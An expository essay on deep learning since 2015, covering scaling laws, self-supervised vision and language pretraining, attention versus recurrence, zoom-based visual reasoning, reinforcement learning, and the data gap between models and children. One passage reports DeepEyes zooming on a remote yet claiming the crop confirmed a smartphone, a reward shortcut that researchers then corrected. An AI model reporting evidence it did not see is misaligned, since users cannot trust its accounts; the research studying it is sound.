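The same year, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained ConvNets on 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. Each tenfold increase in the number of images improved performance on several vision tasks by about the same amount, and performance had not levelled off at 300 million.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made similar measurements on language models in 2020. They tested models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion (excluding those that store the vocabulary) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024). Doubling the data lowered the loss, the average error per token, by about 6%, and doubling the number of weights lowered it by about 5%. They recommended using most additional computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they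 recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, found in 2022 that this advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. (Kaplan and colleagues' small models had misled them. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the difference to how they had counted computation and tuned those models.) Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, still take as their starting point:

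L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, calculated with natural logarithms.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The published value is 1.69.
- A/N^α is the additional loss from having only N weights, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the additional loss from seeing only D tokens, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the model's size to a camera's aperture and the data to its exposure time. Increasing either can improve the results, but both use the same limited computing budget. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6·N·D operations, since each weight takes part in roughly six calculations per token.

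To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size. The formula gives these values:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

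Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it read. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad knowledge test, against 60% for Gopher.

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that the loss follows a power law because predicting text takes a huge number of separate facts and skills, some needed constantly and most rarely. Suppose the k-th most common is needed with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.34, and a model has room for the N most common. The total frequency of everything it lacks is then proportional to 1/N^0.34, which matches the published α. There is always more to learn, but each addition is rarer than the last, so each doubling of N helps less than the one before. The same assumption predicts a β of 0.25, because rare skills seldom appear in a small amount of text. That is close to the published 0.28 but not to a later correction of 0.37, so the idea explains the curve's shape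 better than its exact numbers.

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the correction in 2024. They recovered the data from a graph in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published constants fit it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It also agreed better with the advice to increase model size and data equally.

### How much data could a larger model save?

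The formula implies that a larger model can reach the same loss with less data, but the saving is limited because the size term can't fall below zero.

If a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). This is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, with the published constants and 2.05^2.73, or about 7.1, with the corrected ones.

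| Model size compared with the best split | Data saving, published constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

Using a larger model to save data also takes more computation. By the published constants, training a model 100 times larger on a sixth of the data takes about 17 times as much computation.

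In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the limit at about ten and argues from this that scale alone can't make language models learn from as little data as people do. The exact limit makes little difference to the argument, because Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data (see "How much more data do networks need than people, and can the gap be closed?").

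The form of the equation matters more than its constants. Because it adds the two terms, it implies that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights repeatedly on small collections of text and found that having less text raised the loss more for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues' older formula also has this property. Applying the same steps to it gives a limit of only about 2.4, so the true saving may well be smaller than the Chinchilla formula suggests.

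### What the loss does not reveal

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. A loss of 1.99 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 13.6% (a geometric average), and a loss of 1.94 means about 14.4%. It would be hard to predict from this difference that Chinchilla would answer 7.5 percentage points more of the test questions correctly. Patel estimates that the largest models in 2026 have about 5 trillion weights and have trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.85, only 0.12 below its value for Chinchilla. This extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but it illustrates that differences users would notice immediately can appear as small changes in loss.

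One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are unrelated to any particular ability. Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317 by also training it on text with some words hidden. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it did no better on two of the eight measures they tested.

Scoring rules can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time answers 11% of the questions correctly, and one that gets each token right 95% of the time answers 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in the abilities of larger models came from this kind of scoring. They may be right about the curves, but a user who needs the whole answer still experiences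 a jump, and a formula for the loss can't predict the model size at which it will happen.

### Which kinds of computation still help?

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that companies have talked about scaling since OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but what they scale has changed. They first scaled the number of weights, then the amount and quality of data, and then reinforcement learning and the long chains of reasoning that models write before answering.

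OpenAI's results from early 2025 show that these kinds of computation help with different things. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and had more pre-training. The much smaller o3-mini was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

| Model | Short factual questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 63% | 37% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 15% | 87% |

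More pre-training improved both scores and was the better way to add knowledge. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped far more with mathematics, where a model can work through a problem in steps, but they could not supply facts the small model had never stored. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by applying it alone to a pre-trained model. The model's score on a similar set of mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71%.

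Reinforcement learning has differently shaped scaling curves, which Devvrit Khatri and colleagues measured in 2025 using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. As computation increased, success rates for a given method and set of tasks rose slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it faster. The curves were regular enough for the researchers to predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early stages.

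More computation can make a model worse if the amount of text is fixed. Baron and colleagues found that following the standard advice for reusing a small collection of text raised the loss beyond a certain amount of computation, though averaging the predictions of several models kept the loss falling.

Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to turn computation into data, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in that many tries. If it succeeds once in a million, the chance is 0.1% for the same number of tries. Pre-training and expert-written examples raise the initial success rate, so they largely determine which problems the additional computation can help with.

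## Which of the review's forecasts about methods came true?

The review correctly predicted that learning without labels would become important, which happened first in language and later in vision. It was also right that attention would matter for processing text, but mostly wrong to expect recurrent networks to be the systems using it. Its forecast that vision systems would advance by learning where to look did not come true for about ten years, though since 2025 a different kind of system has partly revived the idea.

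### Training signals without labels

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term". They gave no date and did not say which method would succeed. Four methods have since become common.

In next-token prediction every token is a label, so a page of 500 tokens provides about 500 training examples. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. With 100 labelled reviews, it did about as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. With extra next-word training on 50,000 unlabelled reviews and the same 100 labelled ones, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10,000.

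Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the network to restore it from what comes before and after. In "the white ___ howled at the moon", for example, the words after the gap help identify the missing word as "wolf". The objective function is the same as in next-token prediction. Google's 2018 language model BERT learned this way, with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (2020) learned from speech in a similar way, by picking out the hidden stretch of a recording from a set of candidates. After fine-tuning on one hour of transcribed speech, it made fewer errors than the best earlier system, which had used 100 hours.

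Masking is less straightforward for images than for text. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that text comes in discrete units from a fixed vocabulary, while pixels are continuous and highly redundant. A network can fill in a hidden patch of blue sky by copying its neighbours, and learns little from doing so. Fu and colleagues therefore always hid the patches where their model predicted a boundary. Their one-billion-parameter model estimated depth in indoor scenes more accurately than Meta's seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. Other researchers train the network to predict a learned representation of the hidden region instead of its pixels, an approach that LeCun favours (see "Where do the three authors stand now?").

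Contrastive learning takes two altered crops of the same photograph and trains the network to give them similar vectors, while keeping those vectors away from the vectors of other photographs. A common loss function is

loss = −ln [exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))],

where s₁ is the similarity between the two matching crops, s₂ to sₙ are the similarities between the first crop and crops of other photographs, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose one crop of a Samoyed has a similarity of 0.8 to the other crop of the same photograph, 0.6 to a white wolf and 0.1 to a car. With τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 3, so the matching crop gets 88% of the total and the loss is 0.13. If the wolf's similarity rose to 0.8, the loss would be 0.69. The other photographs are essential, because without them the network could satisfy the task by giving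 every image the same vector.

In 2020, Ting Chen, Hinton and two colleagues at Google introduced SimCLR, which used a loss of this kind. They fine-tuned their networks on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 photographs per category. The largest network's top five guesses included the right label 85.8% of the time, a better result than AlexNet's with all the labels. Much of the improvement over AlexNet came from using a larger and more modern network. An ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR reached 75.5%, against 48.4% for the same network trained on those labels alone.

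Image–text matching applies the same loss to photographs and their captions. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one network for images and one for text. In a batch of 32,768 captioned photographs, training raises the similarity of each photograph to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other 32,767. To classify a new photograph, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a Samoyed", and picks the one most similar to the photograph. After training on 400 million pairs from the web, CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.2 million ImageNet labels.

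### How far can a network get with images alone?

The best-known current test is DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained using two copies of one network, a "student" and a "teacher". Both receive crops of the same photograph and assign each crop to a mixture of about 256,000 unnamed categories that emerge during training. Gradient descent adjusts the student so that its mixture for one crop matches the teacher's for another. The student must also match the teacher on patches hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. A balancing step spreads the images over the categories, so the two copies cannot agree by putting every image in one category.

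Siméoni and colleagues tested the features by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. They also tested the classifier on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places.

| Model | Supervision in pre-training | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (Google) | Category labels | 89.5% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder (Meta) | Captions | 89.3% | 80.2% |
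| SigLIP 2 (Google) | Captions | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 (Meta) | None | 88.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 (Meta, 2023) | None | 87.3% | 66.4% |

The table supports the forecast well, although ViT-22B's figures come from a slightly different procedure. Features learned without labels or captions are now nearly as good for recognising objects as features learned with them. DINOv3 was clearly better than the models trained on captions at tasks that depend on where things are, such as outlining objects or following them through a video.

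People still strongly influenced what DINOv3 learned, because they chose its images. Siméoni and colleagues began with 17 billion photographs from Instagram and selected a balanced 1.7 billion. They added images that resembled those in existing research collections, and a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet photographs, without their labels. In a shorter test run, a model trained on this mixture identified plant and animal species with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw Instagram collection.

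After about 200,000 training steps, the network kept getting better at classification but got worse at outlining objects, because its representations of patches began to resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the image. The team fixed this by pulling the similarities between patches back towards those in an earlier version of the network.

Whether a self-supervised model saves labels depends on the task and on what it is compared with. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026) tested networks on microscope images of cells, starting from random weights and using very few labelled cells. The best self-supervised network reached an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 47.4%, compared with 35.4% for the best network trained on labels alone. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) reports that DINOv3 outlined fractures in borehole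 walls better than rival models while using half as many labelled images. This advantage disappeared with the smallest sets of labelled images.

Deivasihamani and Puttashamachar (2026), in *Does It Depend on the Split?*, found no saving in labelled images. They compared a frozen DINOv3, pre-trained on 493 million satellite images, with a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 at identifying tree species from the air. DINOv3 scored 0.329 and the ResNet-50 scored 0.320 with 343 labelled images, and both scored 0.506 with 3,312. But the ResNet-50 had itself been pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, so the experiment compares two kinds of pre-training and is weak evidence about training without any. Overlapping images can also easily distort such comparisons. The ResNet-50 had clearly won on the data set's official test, but 29% of the test images overlapped images used for training or tuning. Copying the label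 of the nearest training or tuning image was right for 84% of those test images.

### Did "unsupervised" mean "self-supervised"?

In 2015 the two terms overlapped only partly. Most of the work on unsupervised learning that the review cited tried to model the input itself, by reconstructing it or generating new examples like it. One example, the denoising autoencoder of 2008, erases some input values and learns to restore them, which is very close to masked prediction. Contrastive learning, however, does not reconstruct anything. CLIP depends on captions that people wrote, so Siméoni and colleagues class it as weakly supervised.

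The review described next-word prediction at length, but as an example of how networks learn to predict target outputs. It did not connect the method to its forecast about unsupervised learning, though the method did most to make that forecast come true. LeCun changed terms in 2019, calling "unsupervised" loaded and confusing because these systems do have right answers to learn from, but Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3* still refers to "unsupervised training". The review explained its forecast by saying that people learn mostly by watching what is around them, "not by being told the name of every object". By that standard, next-token prediction, masked prediction and DINOv3 all count as unsupervised learning, and the forecast was right.

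The review's remark that pre-training "was only needed for small data sets" referred to the layer-by-layer method of 2006. It looks much worse now that every leading language model depends on pre-training, but a version of it still holds. ViT-22B shows that training on labels works about as well as pre-training without them when there are billions of labels. Few tasks have that many, so the review's exception for small data sets turned out to cover most uses.

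### Attention with and without recurrence

For language, the review predicted that systems built on recurrent networks would become much better once they learned "strategies for selectively attending to one part at a time". This prediction held at first. The translation systems of 2014 encoded a whole sentence as one vector, and a second network produced the translation from it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio let the second network draw on each word of the original. Their score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks with attention.

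In 2017 the transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence. The smaller of the two versions Vaswani and colleagues tested scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 24.6 for Google's recurrent system, and took about a seventh of the computation to train. Nearly all leading language models since then have been transformers. Each of their layers runs many attention operations in parallel, and each operation can draw on the whole preceding text rather than one part at a time. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were right that attention would be important, but they expected it to improve recurrent networks, not replace them.

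Recurrence has come back because attention needs a lot of memory for long texts. An attention layer stores two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which it compares with the current token's query, and a value, which it includes in an average weighted by those comparisons. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, every token adds 256 numbers, so a million tokens need 256 million. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size. Three-quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are recurrent, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives their state as 128 by 128, or 16,384 numbers. An attention layer's stored keys and values exceed that after 64 tokens.

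These layers update their memory by the delta rule, which writes only the difference between what the memory returns for a key and what it should return. If the memory returns 3 and should return 5, the rule adds 2, whereas adding the new value outright would make the memory return 8. A learned gate also lets old contents fade, much as in a long short-term memory network. Unlike that network, these layers apply no non-linear function to the state between steps, so training can combine the effects of many steps and compute them in parallel. This removes much of the practical disadvantage that had led researchers to abandon recurrence.

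However, a fixed-size state cannot hold everything. With keys of 128 numbers, at most 128 can be completely independent, and beyond that the stored items start to interfere with each other. Current designs therefore keep some full attention. According to *Kimi K3*, the open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *Kimi Linear*, the company's 2025 report on the design, found that the mixture did better than full attention alone under matched conditions. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids the recurrent layers help to build the query and the attention layers look up the answer. These hybrids are closer to the review's forecast than the original transformer was.

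### Learning where to look

The authors expected much of the progress in vision to come from ConvNets combined with recurrent networks that "use reinforcement learning to decide where to look". They based this on the human eye, which sees sharply only in a small central area and has to move to take in a scene. The evidence in 2015 was a system that read house numbers.

According to *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026), such systems were largely limited to simple tasks like recognising digits until 2019, when one reached 75% on ImageNet. By then, networks that process the entire image at once were well ahead. One difficulty is that jumping to a new location is a discrete choice, and backpropagation cannot pass an error signal through it. The system therefore has to learn from trial and reward, which gives a much noisier signal.

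Berreby and colleagues think earlier researchers also concentrated on the wrong part of the problem, choosing where to look rather than understanding each glimpse. They reason that a system that understands and remembers each glimpse perfectly will eventually take in a still scene wherever it looks, but that choosing glimpses well can't make up for understanding them badly. They therefore left out reinforcement learning and gave their network small crops from random places at random zoom levels. The network keeps a running memory of the scene and learns to reproduce DINOv3's representation of the whole image. After a billion glimpses and some fine-tuning, it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, a record for this approach but a few points below the best networks that see the whole image at once.

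Most progress in vision came instead from larger networks, more images and the pre-training methods described above. Recent models also learn from other models. *C-RADIOv4* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes training a single network to imitate three existing ones, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with a method that does not involve choosing where to look.

Very large photographs have made it useful again for a model to choose where to look. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, calculate that a 45-megapixel photograph would take about 44,000 tokens in a typical model, so models shrink it first. At a limit of 3.8 megapixels, a detail 50 pixels wide shrinks to about 15 pixels. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 popularised a remedy in which the model, while reasoning, crops part of the original image, enlarges it and looks again. Others soon trained models to do this by reinforcement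 learning, and *S1-VL* (2026) cites one, DeepEyes, as evidence that the skill can emerge from such training alone. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the model writes some reasoning, specifies a rectangle, receives the enlarged crop, and continues until it answers. It earns a reward for a correct answer and smaller ones for using few steps and the right format.

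This approach does revive the forecast. The shrunken photograph and the sharp crop even correspond to the eye's blurred peripheral vision and sharp central vision. But the networks are pre-trained transformers that could already interpret images, and the final stage of reinforcement learning only adds the zooming.

The zooming's contribution is also doubtful. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which most of the improvement came from the model's own abilities, not from the crops. Lin and colleagues edited a street photograph of a woman holding up a smartphone so that she held a calculator or a television remote instead. DeepEyes zoomed in on the remote but then wrote that the enlarged image confirmed a smartphone. When it received only the crop, in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote".

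The model makes this mistake because people holding up a small object in the street are usually holding a phone, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct reading. Lin and colleagues changed the training so that a correct answer earned extra reward when the model also got the other versions of the same photograph right. A model that ignores the object can solve at most one in 27 sets of three, by guessing evenly among the three answers. With the new reward, their smaller model solved 63.3% of the test sets, compared with 59.3% under standard training. It zoomed in on the object no more often than a model trained on each version separately, but it read the object correctly more often.

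Zooming may be a temporary aid. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) trained a model to describe in words what a closer look would reveal, using only the original image, and reported strong results with much less computation.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The review mentioned reinforcement learning only for vision and video games, but the method's largest role since then has been in language models. Pre-training had taught GPT-3 to continue a text, and a likely continuation of a question is not always a helpful answer. In 2022 OpenAI asked people to compare pairs of GPT-3's answers, trained a second network to predict which answer they would prefer, and used those predictions as the reward for further training. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

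Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers can do without the human comparisons. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts each problem several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts is correct, it scores about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, and training makes the first more likely and the rest less so. If all four fail, every score is zero, which is why this training needs at least an occasional success. (What this training adds to reasoning is a matter for "Can learned representations handle new combinations and reasoning?")

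The same approach now extends to long tasks that involve running programs. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot trained K3 this way in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model's mistakes can't damage anything else.

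## How much more data do networks need than people, and can the gap be closed?

A leading language model trains on roughly 50,000 to 500,000 times as much text as a person hears and reads by adulthood. That ratio exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency, because the model also learns far more facts than any person. Models trained on a child-sized amount of text come fairly close to people on common grammar tests, but they learn very little about the world from it. The best methods for learning more from a fixed collection of text reduce the amount needed by a factor of about five.

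### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words in 18 years, which fits Patel's figure of about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so Patel's summary, "close to a million fold", fits only the top of the range.

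Other estimates are similar. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) put the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on human-sized amounts of text, calculates that Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Recent open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, 10 to 30 times as much as Chinchilla.

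The gap also appears in other skills. The figures below come from Patel and from a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap is an illusion.

| Skill | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | About 200 million miles for Waymo's cars, and 10 billion for Tesla's with a driver supervising |
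| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | Less than a year to become competitive | About 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of self-play for DeepMind's AlphaStar |

The language row compares learners at different levels of performance, so it isn't a fair measure of sample efficiency. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which nobody learns from 200 million tokens. A fair measurement has to give both learners the same data or compare how much data each needs to reach the same level of performance.

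Researchers began making such comparisons in 2015, the year of the review. That December, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, a ConvNet 13.5%, and a ConvNet designed to compare pairs of images 8%. A program that described each character as a sequence of pen strokes had the lowest error rate, 3.3%. The program and the networks had all first learned from characters in other alphabets, so the program's advantage came largely from its built-in assumption about how people write.

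In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed the need for data first among ten limitations of deep learning. As an example, he defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can immediately say whether they have any schmisters, whereas the networks of the time needed many examples. Today's language models can use such a definition as soon as it appears in the prompt, but researchers disagree about whether that counts as human-like learning.

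### Models trained on a child's worth of text

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, currently allows entrants up to 10 million words of text in one track and 100 million in another, and they may go through the text about ten times (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

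The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed was GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 contest and learns from both next-token and masked prediction. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their combined judgements reach 96%.

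More text seems to add little on this test. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on thousands of times as much text. We can therefore infer very little from the large ratios in the table about how much text a network needs to learn ordinary grammar.

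The results are worse for rare constructions. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first one would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom hear sentences that would correct this mistake, and Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Small models trained on 10 million to 50 million words do barely better than guessing at forming questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute Chomsky's argument, contrary to what some researchers have claimed. The results don't prove it either, because a different network without built-in grammar might still succeed.

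Small models have also learned little about how the world works. EWoK tests basic world knowledge by having a model choose the more plausible of two continuations in a given context. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5%, the highest in the 100-million-word track when the paper was written. Guessing gives 50%. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading entries from September in the 10-million-word track. The entries scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing would have scored 37.5%. Their grammar scores were between 67% and 73%, lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, perhaps partly because the 2024 contest put no limit on how many times a model could be trained on the same text.

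A child hears most sentences once, so even ten passes through the training text give a network more repetition than a child gets. The text also differs from what a child hears, since the official 100-million-word collection includes film subtitles, children's books and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) came closer to a child's experience by using transcripts of home recordings from cameras worn by children aged six months to three years in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, which ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens, and another on all 2.8 million tokens together.

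| Training data for the same small GPT-2 model | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

Guessing scores 50% on both tests. Feng and colleagues call the improvement in grammar with more data acceptable, but they mean the rate of improvement, and the models trained on single families learned hardly any grammar. Measures of word meaning improved more slowly, and world knowledge did not improve at all. The recordings captured only part of what each child heard, so the experiment can't show what a model would learn from a child's full input. It did show that the quantity of speech is not all that matters, because models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points.

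Synthetic text gave better results. When Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million words of simple dialogues written by GPT-4, scores on all four of their tests rose steadily. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a language model to summarise and translate the BabyLM text. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score 11 points above their baseline and put them first in the competition's multilingual track when they submitted. These gains are useful in practice but weak evidence about sample efficiency, because the model that wrote or rewrote the text was trained on an enormous amount of text.

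Frank suggested three reasons for children's advantage: the concepts they already have, the sights and sounds that accompany words, and their conversations with other people. BabyLM entrants have tried to supply the last two. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of the earlier entries trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines, and none of those that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the best text-only entries. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what children see and hear, and few teams trained on them, with only one such entry in 2025.

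Imitating the form of children's input has not reliably helped either. Entrants often present easy text first, but this has not consistently improved results. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as much Wikipedia text. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways.

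### Is the comparison fair?

People use what they already know when they learn something new. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this helps by removing familiar cues from a platform video game. They replaced keys, ladders and monsters with plain blocks, added distracting objects, and filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. Masking the main visual cues together increased the time people took to finish the game from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves. A learning program with curiosity-driven exploration, tested on a smaller version of the game, was mostly unaffected because it had never used those cues.

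The experiment is good evidence that people's speed on a new game depends on what they already know, but it doesn't measure how much data they needed to learn it. If a child learned about ladders and gravity from very little experience, we would still need to explain how the child learned so much from so little data.

One explanation for the gap is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. Patel objects that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes at most, while a model with 5 trillion weights takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The genome therefore can't store anything like a trained network. But an inductive bias can take up very little space. Convolution can be specified in a few lines of code, yet the first vision transformers needed a vast number of images to make up for not having it. The genome would have room for many such biases, and also for drives such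 as curiosity, which determine what a child pays attention to.

The LessWrong essay describes an experiment from 2026 that supports this possibility. Before showing a transformer any language, Lee and colleagues trained it on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made its later training on text up to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than ordinary web text did even when there was ten times as much of it. A short program that contains no language can therefore supply a useful starting point for learning it. However, the saving was far less than a factor of 1,000.

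Children also see and hear. LeCun estimated in 2024 that the eyes of a four-year-old have sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. The LessWrong essay lowers this estimate considerably, because LeCun assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second, while measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits. With an allowance for overlap between the two eyes, that gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits in the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 160 trillion bits, so the child still receives about 15 times as much.

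Patel replies that people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods might carry over to AI, made the same point in a comment on the essay and put vision at more than 99% of sensory data. If that is right, a blind child takes in only about a seventh as much information as the text collection holds, and the volume of information can't be the explanation. By the essay's guess, though, the other senses together might carry about as much information as vision, and a blind child would then take in far more than a language model. Nobody in the exchange settled which estimate is better. Patel's example of deaf people avoids this uncertainty because it concerns language. Those who rely on signing and reading encounter far fewer than 200 million tokens and still master language.

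**Brain size.** The brain has 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger than a model with 5 trillion weights. Under the scaling formula, extra size could reduce the data needed by less than a factor of ten, but the formula describes today's networks and may not apply to the brain.

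The essay argues that network size matters more for driving. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion four-bit weights, several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. Byrnes replied that if experience and size explained the difference, someone could give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. No existing program can do this. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

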